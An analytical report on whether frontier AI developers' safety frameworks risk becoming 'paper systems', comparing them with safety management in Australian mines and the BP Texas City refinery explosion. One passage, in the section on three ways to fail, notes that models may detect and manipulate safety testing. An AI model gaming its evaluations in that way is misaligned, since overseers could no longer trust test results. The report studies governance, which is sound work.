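# Can frontier AI developers' safety frameworks avoid becoming paper systems?

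## What are frontier safety frameworks, and what is a paper system?

One Australian coal mine required miners to complete a written job safety card at the start of every shift and before every new job. Gunningham and Sinclair's *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (2009) found that miners commonly took home a week's worth of cards and filled them in before the jobs came up.

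The companies that build the most capable AI models have each written a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how the company will test its strongest models for severe risks and what safeguards each level of risk requires. Mines, refineries and chemical plants have decades of experience with similar safety systems, which operators write for themselves. Some of those systems changed how people worked, but others were paper systems, meaning that they were written down but not followed in practice. This report examines whether AI developers' frameworks can avoid becoming paper systems.

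### How a framework works

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for models in use. Nine set out conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

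Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers models from its Google DeepMind laboratory, lays out the steps in order. An imaginary model, Model X, can show how they work.

Google first identifies the main foreseeable ways in which a model could cause severe harm. It has settled on four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people's beliefs; and a joint category for models that speed up AI research or escape human control. Suppose that Model X is an unusually strong programmer, so cyberattacks are the main worry.

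For each area, Google sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. The threshold is the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause the harm. A model reaches the cyberattack threshold if it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google also sets an alert threshold, meant to be triggered while a model is still some distance below the capability threshold.

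Google then runs its tests before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. The testers give Model X supporting software and extra computing time, since its eventual users will have them too, and set it tasks based on the attack scenarios. If it breaks into enough practice networks to set off the alert, staff judge how close it is to the threshold itself, with help from outside experts "as needed". If they find that the model is still far from the threshold and the risk is acceptable, they may reset the alert. Later versions of Model X go through the full assessment again only if they have meaningfully new abilities and Google believes these could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

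If staff conclude that Model X has reached the threshold, Google applies two sorts of safeguard. The first protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can remove every other protection. For cyber-capable models, Google recommends a security level that combines a baseline from the research institute RAND with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It does not recommend a higher level, arguing that defenders will also be able to automate their work and that tighter security would slow innovation. The second limits what users can do with the model. It includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring use, checking users' identities and paying outsiders to report weaknesses. Staff test these defences by attacking them, and write up the remaining risk along with a safety case, a structured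 argument that the model is safe enough to release.

What Google calls "the appropriate governance function" can approve release only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google sets no numerical threshold for that judgement. The considerations it lists include how well the safeguards held up in testing, how widely the company plans to release the model and what rival models already offer. If a competitor's public model is just as capable and less well protected, Google counts the added risk from Model X as smaller. For misuse risks such as cyberattacks, Google requires the limits on users for outside release but not for use within the company.

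Finally, if a model that has reached a threshold poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities. It watches for incidents after release and may revise the safety case in response. It reviews the framework, and its own adherence to it, at least once a year.

Real models have crossed these thresholds. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed its model Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first model it had put there. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. On paper, OpenAI's lower threshold, "High", calls for safeguards against misuse before release, while "Critical" also calls for safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the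 model.

### The main frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI follow much the same sequence as Google but differ over what they promise and when they report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures the company plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic reports on its models together every three to six months, and its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether each risk assessment is adequate. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), bases its case about misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) on eight numbered claims, then lists ways the analysis could be wrong.

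OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the company's own approach to the most serious risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets its legal duties. When OpenAI (2026) published the legal document, it called the older one "the foundation" of its approach. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework. xAI (2026), the maker of the Grok models, commits to going ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. One of its options for a risky model is to give only trusted partners and government agencies access to the full functions.

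| Developer | Framework | Version | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | CBRN; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
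| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 June 2026 | CBRN; offensive cyber; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

### Why regulators let firms write their own rules

Management-based regulation requires an organisation to find its own hazards, plan how to control them and keep checking that the plan works. Other rules prescribe a specific measure, such as a guardrail of a set height in a mine, or set a performance limit, such as a maximum level of dust in the air over an eight-hour day, and let the mine decide how to meet it. Organisations usually respond to management-based regulation with a safety management system, which is their written procedures, duties, records and audits for finding and controlling hazards. A company's head office can also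 require such a system at its sites. In Australian mining, large companies set common standards for all their mines, and by 2009 two of the three mining jurisdictions required safety management systems by law.

Regulators choose this approach when the firm knows the hazard best. Mines differ, and Gunningham and Sinclair argue that detailed central rules work badly with such variety. A firm that designs its own controls can also look for the cheapest ones that work, and can go beyond the legal minimum.

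The argument is at least as strong for frontier AI. A developer has its model for months before anyone else does, and even the developer is often unsure what safeguards the model will need. Google leaves some safeguards undecided until a model reaches a threshold, because it cannot always anticipate what will suit models beyond the current frontier. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A legislature that prescribed specific safeguards would be guessing, and its rules would soon be out of date. Performance limits have a different problem. An inspector can sample dust every week, but the harms that these frameworks address are rare and enormous, and nobody wants to wait for them to happen to find out whether a developer has met the limit.

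The regulator gives up precision. An inspector can measure a guardrail whether or not the mine's managers are honest. But a duty to assess the risks before starting a job can be interpreted in many ways, mostly by the people who have to follow it, so a great deal depends on whether they want the system to work.

Many of these systems follow a cycle known as plan, do, check, act. A mine operator plans by identifying a hazard, such as a weak roof, and choosing a control, such as extra supports. The operator then installs the supports, checks whether they hold through inspections and incident reports, and acts on the findings by correcting the work or the plan. The frameworks follow the same cycle. Developers plan by naming risks and setting thresholds, then test models and apply safeguards. They check through monitoring after release and a yearly review, and act by revising the safeguards or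 the framework.

An organisation can close a gap between rule and practice by changing either one. On its page of past policy versions, Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after the policy's three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, poorer tests. The reason is sensible, and Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself. But an organisation that always changed its rules to fit its work would look compliant on paper while its rules had no effect on what it did.

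### Paper systems and three ways to fail

A paper system is a safety management system that exists in documents and records but does little to shape how people work. Two older terms from the study of organisations help explain how one develops. Ritualism is following a safety procedure without expecting it to achieve anything, and decoupling is the separation of formal policy from actual practice. Gunningham and Sinclair saw a great deal of both, and they say the gap between corporate rules "in the books" and "in action" is often a chasm.

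The job safety cards involve both decoupling and ritualism, but decoupling can also happen without ritualism. If miners ignore the cards, an auditor finds them blank and knows that something is wrong, but if miners fill them in at home, the auditor finds a complete set. Ritualism is therefore harder to detect from records, and outsiders mostly have to judge AI developers by the records they publish.

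When people call a framework hollow they may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The document may be too weak to matter. Almost any conduct would satisfy a framework that commits the developer to "consider" safeguards "where appropriate". A careful reader can find this fault in the text without knowing what happens inside the company.

People may fail to follow a sound document. The rule about the cards was reasonable, since a miner who stopped to think about the next job might well have spotted a hazard. The AI equivalent would be a developer that promised to test every major model before release, then skipped the tests, or ran them after deciding to release the model and filed the results. Finding this out takes evidence of what the developer actually did, such as dates, internal records and accounts from people willing to talk.

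Staff may also follow the document faithfully without reducing the risk. For example, a miner might honestly fill in every card, but the form might have no question about gas. Such a system is not strictly a paper system, since it does shape the work, but it leaves the miner no safer. AI developers have particular reason to worry about this failure because they rely mainly on tests, which the model being tested may recognise. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that its models will keep meeting the standard it recommends on sabotage, since they may be increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing.

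A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for the others. Tougher wording does not help if nobody acts on it, and a developer that carries out useless tests on schedule will still pass a compliance audit. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review does not cover whether the outcomes were good. Such a review can reveal that a framework is not being followed, but it is little help in detecting one that is weak or ineffective.

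### The duty to publish and follow a framework

The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and governments have since passed laws based on them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, as quoted by METR. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, including how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer largely decides where those thresholds lie.

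New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same approach. It will require frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to write a safety and security framework, put it into practice and keep it up to date. The Code specifies more of the framework's content than SB 53 does. For each risk, signatories must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one above what the current model has reached. The Code also covers how the developer's organisation manages risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, has headings for allocating resources and promoting a healthy risk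 culture. Developers still write the tiers and decide what level of risk is acceptable themselves.

These laws have already influenced the documents. xAI takes its four risk areas from the Code, and OpenAI's legal framework covers the same four. That framework is both OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the Code. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate document. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore each have a framework written to satisfy the law that is separate from their best-known one.

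Of the three failures, a legal duty to publish a framework and comply with it most directly addresses frameworks that developers don't follow, because breaking a published promise can now be illegal. The duty does much less about weak frameworks and may even encourage them, since a developer that promises little is less likely to break its promises. A developer can also fully satisfy the duty with a framework that staff follow exactly but that makes no one safer.

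## Why did the same safety system work at some mines and fail at others?

A company that sincerely wants its staff to follow a safety procedure may still end up with a paper system. Gunningham and Sinclair saw this at several mines, while people at other mines used the same head office's procedures effectively. They studied two Australian companies, which they call Minerals Inc and Coal Company because they promised participants anonymity.

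### Two companies and thirteen mines

The researchers spent two days at each of 13 mines, five in Minerals Inc and eight in Coal Company. They held 151 private interviews, about half with managers and half with workers, and spoke to another 12 people in corporate management. Both companies also gave them confidential data, and they used five years of it to calculate a safety score for each mine. The score combined lost-time injuries (those that keep someone off work), all recordable injuries and company audit results, with the latest year counting five times as much as the earliest.

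Minerals Inc had grown by buying mines and left most decisions to the people running them. Its head office was unhappy with the company's safety record, and about seven years before the study it imposed one set of standards on every mine. Each had to run a safety management system, undergo audits, log problems in a shared database and carry out safety observations, in which a manager watches people work and gives them feedback. The company's record improved, and some of its mines won industry awards. But the worst of the five mines performed about twice as badly as the best.

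*‘Culture Eats Systems for Breakfast’* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2011) gives the scores of five mines in one company, apparently the same five. A lower score means a better safety record.

| Mine | Score | What interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | Formerly among the company's worst; closed, then reopened with a selected workforce |
| B | 62% | Same history as Mine A |
| C | 77% | Remote site, few experienced miners, high turnover of managers |
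| D | 96% | Lasting anger over managers' conduct during a strike |
| E | 98% | Ageing workforce that expected the mine to close |

Geology and equipment do not seem to explain the gap, although people at one of the mines often had to wade through knee-deep, opaque water. The two best mines had little in common physically, since one was underground and the other open-cut, and both had been among the company's worst performers before head office brought in its standards. All five mines also came under the same state's regulations.

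The scores at Coal Company's eight mines had a similar spread, with three clear leaders, two laggards and three in between. But Coal Company had until very recently let each mine handle safety in its own way and was only beginning to introduce common standards, so Minerals Inc is the better test of how one system works at different sites.

### How people came to go through the motions

At the three lower-ranked Minerals Inc mines, workers deeply distrusted their managers' motives and abilities. Some kept quiet about incidents for fear that they would "get nailed for something", as one crew member put it. Others thought the procedures were there mainly to protect managers. Miners who believe this have little reason to fill in a form honestly, because they expect managers to use it against them. Refusing to fill it in could also get them into trouble, so it is easier to submit something harmless.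 Gunningham and Sinclair found that workers who distrusted their managers ignored incident reporting or trivialised it, and took little interest in reporting near misses.

Some of this distrust was much older than the safety system. Australian mining has a long history of strikes, lockouts and fatal disasters, and companies had recently weakened the unions by moving workers onto individual contracts. At most of the weaker mines, workers also had a grievance specific to that mine. At Mine D, managers had dug coal themselves during a pay strike about four years earlier, and the resentment had spread to people who had played no part in the dispute. At one Coal Company mine, workers isolated the managers they blamed for attempted job cuts, hoping to force them out. After an event like that, workers tended to dismiss every new safety measure, even the genuine ones, as insincere.

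Deputies had a different problem. They are the lowest-level managers in an underground mine and often the only ones a crew sees, especially outside the day shift. Senior managers therefore depend on them both to apply the safety system and to report what is going on. But deputies come from the crews, work with them every day and worry about losing their friends. Supervisors had also reprimanded several deputies for safety decisions that reduced production. One recalled having "the rug pulled" in this way and was determined not to let it happen again. Deputies who enforced the system risked criticism from both their crews and their supervisors, so it was safer for them to ignore it or apply it in name only.

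The middle managers above the deputies included shift supervisors, engineers and under-managers. Many thought that their real job was production and that the system was an extra burden. Some dismissed it as "paper shuffling". It also made them more accountable, which they saw as a threat to their independence. At the weaker mines they let safety actions pile up. These are tasks, such as repairing a damaged guard, that the system assigns to someone after a problem is found. One under-manager described them as a malicious attempt to control middle managers' behaviour. In the 2011 working paper, Gunningham and Sinclair report that middle managers openly admitted to giving safety briefings only as a formality and to not acting on audit recommendations. These mines therefore carried out the "check" stage of the plan, do, check, act cycle but not the "act" stage.

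Pressure to produce coal could lead even willing workers to treat safety procedures as a ritual. At the Coal Company mine where miners filled in job safety cards at home, managers told workers to put safety first while pressing them harder to meet production targets. Workers said that managers hadn't trained them properly to use the cards or set aside time for them, and that anyone who stopped to complete one for each new job would be in trouble for wasting time. "You can't have it both ways," one crew member said. Filling in a week's cards at home met both demands, since managers got their paperwork and lost no production. Gunningham and Sinclair (2011) also report in *A Cluster of Mistrust* that some miners ticked the boxes without thinking about the risks, and others completed the card after finishing the job.

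Bonuses had a similar effect at the weaker mines in the working paper. They mostly rewarded production, and managers who were already behind avoided changes that would have reduced output in the short run, even when those changes might have improved both safety and production in the long run.

At Coal Company the mine managers also doubted their head office. Head office had adopted common safety standards reluctantly, under pressure from new regulations, the company's rapid growth and the example of its competitors. One corporate leader admitted to losing interest when reading charts of safety systems. A mine manager predicted that the new standards "won't have any impact on what we do at this mine". Some mine managers thought their own arrangements were far better and that head office would drag them down to the level of other sites. A manager who thinks this but still has to pass an audit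 has reason to prepare the documents and carry on as before. An interviewee in *A Cluster of Mistrust* described such a group, who paid lip service to head office's programme and did nothing about it until the last minute.

Ritualism was the most common response among workers and middle managers at both companies, although some middle managers resisted openly. People had different reasons for it. The crew member feared blame, the deputy wanted to keep the crew's friendship, the supervisor was short of time and the mine manager thought head office was incompetent. An auditor who saw only the completed forms could not have told these cases apart. Retraining the crew would not have helped a deputy whose supervisor overruled every stoppage.

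### What the best mines had in common

At the best mines, managers answered complaints quickly. Workers accepted a refusal if someone had looked into the matter and told them why nothing would change. At some weaker mines, managers just pinned their responses to a noticeboard, whereas at better ones they went back to the person who had made the report. Knowing that someone had read it gave that person a reason to make another.

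Workers at these mines also helped shape the procedures. Miners usually resist safety observations because they suspect managers of looking for a worker to blame. At one mine, though, managers involved a respected and influential group of miners early, and these miners came to regard the programme as their own. Gunningham and Sinclair report that the mine's workforce adopted it enthusiastically.

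The better mines gave their supervisors more support. They had trouble with their deputies too, but managers had worked harder to train the deputies, given them more responsibility and backed their decisions. At Mines A and B, the company put the crews' direct supervisors in charge of whole shifts, which removed a layer of management. Workers felt that one of their own was now running the day's work.

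Most importantly, the mine manager was willing to stop production for safety. At one high-ranking mine, the manager had shut down the whole operation, at great expense, to deal with a safety problem. Workers can't check whether a manager who says safety comes first is sincere, so a costly shutdown is much better evidence. It also made people lower down more willing to stop work themselves. At Mines A and B, middle managers and supervisors said they would halt work if they had to, and several gave examples of having done so.

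Mines with more of these features tended to have better records, though not every good mine had all of them. The company's internal audits found far fewer overdue safety actions at Mines A and B, and substantially more incident reports, especially of near misses. So a long list of reported problems may be a sign that a mine's safety system is working. An outsider who ranked the five mines by near-miss reports, with the fewest first, could easily have put the worst mines at the top.

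### Can closer surveillance make things worse?

Both head offices relied on audits, performance tracking and individual accountability to make the mines comply. A senior manager at Minerals Inc described the approach as setting expectations, helping people meet them, holding them accountable and disciplining them where necessary. Gunningham and Sinclair argue that it can backfire. They cite the psychologist Tom Tyler, who holds that people take surveillance as a sign of distrust and become less motivated. Resentful staff then do just enough to satisfy the auditor, and head office finds that little has improved and sends more auditors. In the worst case, audits become what Michael Power, who wrote *The Audit Society*, calls "rituals of comfort". The best mines gave workers and site managers more discretion.

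The interviews support part of this argument. Many middle managers said they felt threatened by the new reporting duties or saw them as a way for their superiors to shift responsibility. At the lowest-ranked sites in *A Cluster of Mistrust*, managers complained that head office treated them as an easy target, and their resistance led to still more intervention.

But the comparison between mines cannot show that surveillance caused the trouble. Minerals Inc imposed the same audits and database on all five mines, so they cannot explain why two did well and three did badly. The company's overall record also improved after it introduced them. Distrust was also common at the weaker Coal Company mines, where head office had until recently intervened little.

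In the working paper, however, the two best mines enforced accountability more strictly than the others. Managers there used the database to assign safety actions to one another, and nobody could remove an action until someone had dealt with it. Anyone with an overdue item had to explain it at a management meeting. At Mines C and E, senior managers neither encouraged nor penalised middle managers enough for them to take the work seriously. Gunningham and Sinclair call delegation and accountability "two sides of the same coin". The best mines gave supervisors the authority to act and the confidence that their superiors would support them, and then expected results. The more plausible lesson of the 2009 study is that people resent checks when they lack the time, authority or support to fix what the checks find, not that managers should check less.

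### Did distrust make the mines unsafe?

Mines with more distrust also had poorer safety, but either can cause the other. A miner who has seen a colleague badly hurt has good reason to doubt the managers, and Gunningham and Sinclair trace some of the industry's distrust to past disasters for which employers shared the blame. Poor results can also bring scrutiny from head office. The mines with the worst relations had the highest turnover of managers, perhaps because managers who failed to improve their mines lost their jobs. Each departure made it harder for workers to get to know and trust the next manager.

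Mines A and B come closest to an experiment. Both had bitter disputes and poor safety records until the company closed them, made the workforce redundant and reopened them as new mines. Managers rehired some former workers and hired others from outside, favouring people who seemed sympathetic to their aims. Within about five years the two mines had the best safety records in the company. The coal and the surroundings had changed little, so this is good evidence that the people and the way they worked together made a large difference.

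It does not isolate trust as the cause, however, because the company changed the workforce, the goals and the management structure at about the same time as it introduced the new safety system. Workers who had watched their colleagues lose their jobs may also have complied out of fear, and workers whom managers had picked for their attitudes might well speak warmly of those managers to a researcher. The absence of a strong union does not seem to have been essential, since one of the two mines confronted the union while the other met it regularly. Gunningham and Sinclair tentatively conclude that dealing directly with the workforce was what mattered, but they do not recommend the closures.

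The safety score includes audit results, so if auditors mark mines down for neglecting their safety systems, those mines will rank low even if few people get hurt there. Some of the link between ritualism and poor safety may therefore come from the way the researchers measured safety. The injury figures, however, probably understate the link. Gunningham and Sinclair (2014), in *The Impact of Safety Culture on Systemic Risk Management*, say that lost-time injury rates can help to compare mines if workers under-report to the same degree everywhere, but the researchers cannot be sure that they do. Their interviews suggest that workers at distrustful mines reported less, which would make the worst mines look safer than they were. Injury rates also mostly reflect common accidents such as slips and falls, so a mine could have a low injury rate and still be at risk of an explosion.

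Other evidence does support the ranking. Corporate managers, asked separately, largely agreed on which mines were best and worst. Auditors from Minerals Inc's international headquarters also put the same two mines clearly ahead. Both groups worked for the company, but the auditors assessed the mines after the fieldwork had ended and against newer standards.

Gunningham and Sinclair chose the mines in consultation with the companies, aiming to include both leaders and laggards. This is a sensible way to learn what separates good mines from bad ones, but it cannot show how common either kind is. They found that poor safety was especially strongly linked to distrust at the site and a lack of commitment among middle managers, which often went together, but they accept that interviews cannot show precisely how much each cause matters. They also could not say whether mining, with its unusually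 bitter history, is typical of other industries, and they still lacked the evidence to decide when they returned to the findings in *Regulatory Theory* (2017).

### Would better management or stricter rules have worked?

Gunningham and Sinclair partly blame Coal Company's failures on how it ran its safety management system, because its head office lacked both skill and commitment. They reject that explanation for Minerals Inc, where a competent head office had spent heavily on a sophisticated system that succeeded at some mines and failed at others. This is a good reason not to blame head office, but a defender of such systems could still blame the managers at the weaker mines, who plainly did run the system badly. However, the system depended on good local managers, and head office could not create them by issuing standards.

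The other objection is that the companies gave the mines too much freedom. If poorly run mines use that freedom to comply only on paper, perhaps head office or the government should write detailed rules for them instead. Gunningham and Sinclair reply that mines differ and the people on site know the hazards best, which is the usual case for letting firms write their own rules. They take this argument from earlier research on regulation, and their study includes no mines under detailed central rules for comparison.

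The job safety cards suggest another reason to doubt that more precise rules would have helped. The rule requiring miners to complete them was already about as precise as a rule can be, but miners got round it easily because it only required them to produce a document. A stricter rule would presumably have made the cards neater without making the work safer. Precise rules are more useful where an inspector can see the result in the mine itself, as with a guardrail.

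Gunningham later found that many people in coal mining would have welcomed more fixed rules. He based a conference talk, *Systematic Risk Management*, on more than 70 interviews with mine managers, inspectors, union officials and others. Middle managers often preferred to be told exactly what to do, because nobody could blame them for an accident if they had followed the rule. If they assessed a risk themselves, they had to answer for their judgement. Gunningham still thought that mines should manage their own risks, provided that they did it properly, but he said that less capable mines needed more direction from inspectors. This position is more qualified than the 2009 reply, because a mine's freedom depends on how well it has managed its risks.

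### Can managers rebuild trust?

In *A Cluster of Mistrust*, Gunningham and Sinclair looked more closely at where distrust comes from. They did 120 interviews at ten coal mines in three companies, choosing mines from the top and bottom of each company's safety ranking. Six features were associated with distrust: a single event that had poisoned relations, a divided workforce, mixed messages about safety, high turnover of senior managers, managers who kept to themselves, and resentment of head office. The three lowest-ranked mines had all six features, one mine had five, another had four, and the five safest had three or fewer.

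Gunningham and Sinclair take this as evidence of a tipping point, beyond which people interpret everything managers do in light of past wrongs. The figures fit a steady relationship just as well, with each extra feature making matters somewhat worse. The researchers also identified the features from interviews at the same ten mines, so they would need to count them at other mines to test for a tipping point. The article is not an entirely separate check on the 2009 study either, because the job safety cards appear in both and the two samples probably overlap.

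The practical findings hold whether or not there is a tipping point. One concerns how companies treat workers who report their own mistakes. Many companies promise not to punish them, but workers at one mine still hid "micro-sleeps", moments when they nodded off at work, sometimes while operating large machines. Managers had told them they would not lose their jobs for reporting one, but they did not believe it. Companies badly need these reports because nobody else may have noticed the lapse, and workers will volunteer them only after seeing that others who did so did not suffer for it.

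Regular contact between managers and miners helped, and its form mattered little. Some managers at the safer mines talked to crews at the change of shift, and others relied on weekly safety committees or barbecues after work. At one of the less safe mines, workers noticed that managers disappeared into their offices whenever the shift changed. It also helped if managers stayed in their jobs longer. Miners often keep the same job for decades, so if they fell out with a manager who was likely to leave within a year or two, they could wait for that manager to go.

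Attitudes to head office could also improve. Site managers at many of the safer mines said they had at first been very sceptical of its safety programmes but had come to see the need for them. Several described this as a difficult personal change. Relations between workers and managers seem to have been harder to repair. Managers at a number of companies had considered closing a troubled mine and hiring a new workforce, as Minerals Inc apparently did. Gunningham and Sinclair warn that this may create new distrust and advise companies to prevent the damage in the first place.

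The industry had not solved the problem by the time of Gunningham's talk. One interviewee told him that "useless paperwork that doesn't control risk" was clogging the mines' systems. Another compared risk assessment to torturing a spy, because if you keep at it long enough "you get the answer you want". Some suspected that senior managers heard only good news and had no idea anything was wrong.

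## What did disaster inquiries find behind the paperwork?

An interviewer can rarely check whether senior managers hear only good news. But after a disaster, official investigators can often get instrument data, emails and board papers, and compare them with what the organisation's documents required.

### Texas City: breaking the rules as usual

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour caught fire, probably when an idling pickup truck backfired. The explosion killed 15 contractors, all in or near temporary office trailers, and injured 180 others.

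The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated the explosion for two years. Its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), draws on 370 interviews and more than 30,000 documents. The written procedure required operators to fill the tower to about six and a half feet and leave the outlet valve on automatic to hold that level. The investigators used five years of computer records to reconstruct 19 start-ups, including the fatal one. In 15 of them, operators filled the tower above nine feet, the highest level its gauge could measure. Only one start-up stayed within the limits for both level and pressure. Managers had not investigated any of the 18 earlier start-ups.

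The operators ignored the procedure because the level often swung sharply during a start-up and could damage the furnace if it fell too low. They kept it high, apparently unaware of the danger of overfilling. Managers never revised the procedure to deal with the swings, yet they certified every year that it was complete and up to date. Unlike the miners who filled in safety cards at home as a formality, these operators were trying to do the job well with instructions that didn't work.

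Staff also ticked off steps that nobody had taken. The procedure called for a check that enough people were on hand for the start-up. A trainee marked the check as done, although the investigators found no sign that anyone had considered staffing. The trainee admitted signing off many other tasks on a trainer's orders without knowing whether they were complete.

The trailers were there because of a similar lapse. BP required a hazard review before anyone placed a trailer near a process unit. Staff put ten trailers beside this unit and reviewed only the first. The review team correctly noted that the trailer was within 350 feet of the equipment, so they had to analyse the risk to the people inside. None of them had learned how to do that analysis, and they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior layout instead. Contractors moved in while two safety actions from the review were still outstanding,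 and the unit's superintendent never approved the move.

In another review, staff concluded that the tower could not credibly overfill, because it had a level gauge and a high-level alarm. But the refinery never put these instruments on its list of critical equipment, and investigators found no record of any work on the gauge in the previous five years. Shortly before the explosion, the gauge showed about eight feet of liquid when the tower held 158 feet. A separate backup alarm should have sounded at about eight feet but failed. On paper the refinery had dealt with the hazard, so there seemed to be no need to look at it again.

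### Who knew about the refinery?

Many people knew that the refinery was in poor condition. In 2002 a new site director thought its equipment was "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study warned of a possible major accident, citing more than 80 leaks of flammable material in two years and many overdue inspections. Executives in London received the study. It recommended a further review of what the process units needed, but nobody carried one out.

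On the CSB's advice, BP also set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine all five of its American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, found more warnings about Texas City. In 2003, BP's own auditors had described the refinery's infrastructure as poor. Its safety plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that the site "kills someone in the next 12-18 months".

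These warnings became weaker on their way up the company. BP's policy required the head of each refinery to send the chief executive an annual safety report. According to the CSB, the reports instead went to the staff of the vice-president for refining, who merged them into one. More senior managers then merged that report with those from other businesses. The 2004 version sent to the chief executive described "real advancements" in safety but did not mention the three major incidents and three deaths at Texas City that year. A committee of the board received a similar compilation.

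BP's managers in London had the 2002 study, so at least some people at the top could have known about the problems. The Baker Panel concluded that executives either did not receive information about problems at particular refineries or did not respond to it effectively. The two inquiries also differ over spending. Capital spending at Texas City fell by 84% between 1992 and 2000, mostly under its previous owner, Amoco, and BP sought budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and again in 2005. The CSB says that cost-cutting harmed safety. The panel agreed that the refineries had not always had the resources they needed, but could not establish whether BP had ever knowingly withheld money for safety.

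Audits did little to close the gap. The panel found that BP's auditors mainly checked whether each refinery had the management systems that the law required, not whether those systems worked. The auditors reported some of the same faults repeatedly, especially late equipment inspections. Allford's *The process safety audit* notes that the British safety regulator made a similar criticism after a fire at the Buncefield fuel depot later in 2005. Auditors there had not checked whether people were using the systems.

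### How low injury rates hid the danger

Texas City had a very low injury rate while its equipment deteriorated, and BP's executives took falling injury rates as a sign that the company's refineries were safe. As at the mines, these rates mostly reflected slips and falls. Process safety, the prevention of rare, large accidents such as explosions and toxic releases, depends on things like sound pipes, working alarms and tested valves. A refinery can lower its injury rate by supplying better ladders even while its alarms are failing, because the failed alarms don't affect the rate until an accident injures someone.

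BP's bonuses reinforced the mistake. In the refinery's bonus scheme for 2003 and 2004, cost targets made up half of the total and safety a tenth. The only safety measure was the injury rate, in which BP counted a death the same as any other recorded injury. In 2004, staff also reported 48,000 observations of how people worked, under a programme that rarely looked at process safety. The refinery had more useful figures, such as the number of relief valves tested and safety actions completed, but nobody's bonus depended on them.

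A bonus for low injury rates also gives workers a reason not to report injuries. BP's internal investigators found no direct evidence that anyone had deliberately hidden incidents, but they thought the bonus scheme could lead people to do so.

Injury rates also misled the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA. It concentrated its inspections on sites with high rates, so a refinery with a low rate attracted less attention. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 serious, wilful violations at Texas City and imposed a $21 million fine, then the largest in its history.

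### What the workforce told the Baker Panel

The Baker Panel wanted to know whether refinery staff followed BP's safety systems or whether these were merely "paper systems". It interviewed hundreds of people, sent in technical reviewers and, in May 2006, surveyed the workforce at all five refineries. In the survey, people rated how far they agreed with 65 statements on matters such as training, equipment and reporting. It was voluntary and anonymous, and 7,451 of 10,298 employees and contractors (72%) took part.

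The refineries differed greatly. The table gives the percentage of operators (the people who run the equipment) who disagreed or tended to disagree with each statement; higher figures are worse.

| Statement (shortened) | Cherry Point | Carson | Whiting | Texas City | Toledo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The culture here encourages people to raise process safety concerns | 1% | 8% | 9% | 23% | 30% |
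| After an incident, management cares more about correcting hazards than assigning blame | 7% | 16% | 25% | 46% | 50% |
| I can challenge my supervisor on process safety without fear | 9% | 12% | 17% | 28% | 25% |
| I can challenge refinery management on process safety without fear | 14% | 21% | 16% | 43% | 52% |

At Texas City and Toledo, far more operators had doubts about what managers would do with a report than doubted that the culture encouraged reporting. Many workers there told interviewers that some incidents went unreported because people feared blame. BP had a confidential hotline for complaints, but most hourly workers the panel interviewed had never heard of it, and others did not believe it was anonymous. Workers at the five refineries used it to raise only two process safety concerns in 2005.

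At Texas City, only 7% of operations managers said that process safety came second to production in their work group, compared with 33% of operators and 46% of contractors. A board that asked only managers would have missed how common this view was among operators and contractors.

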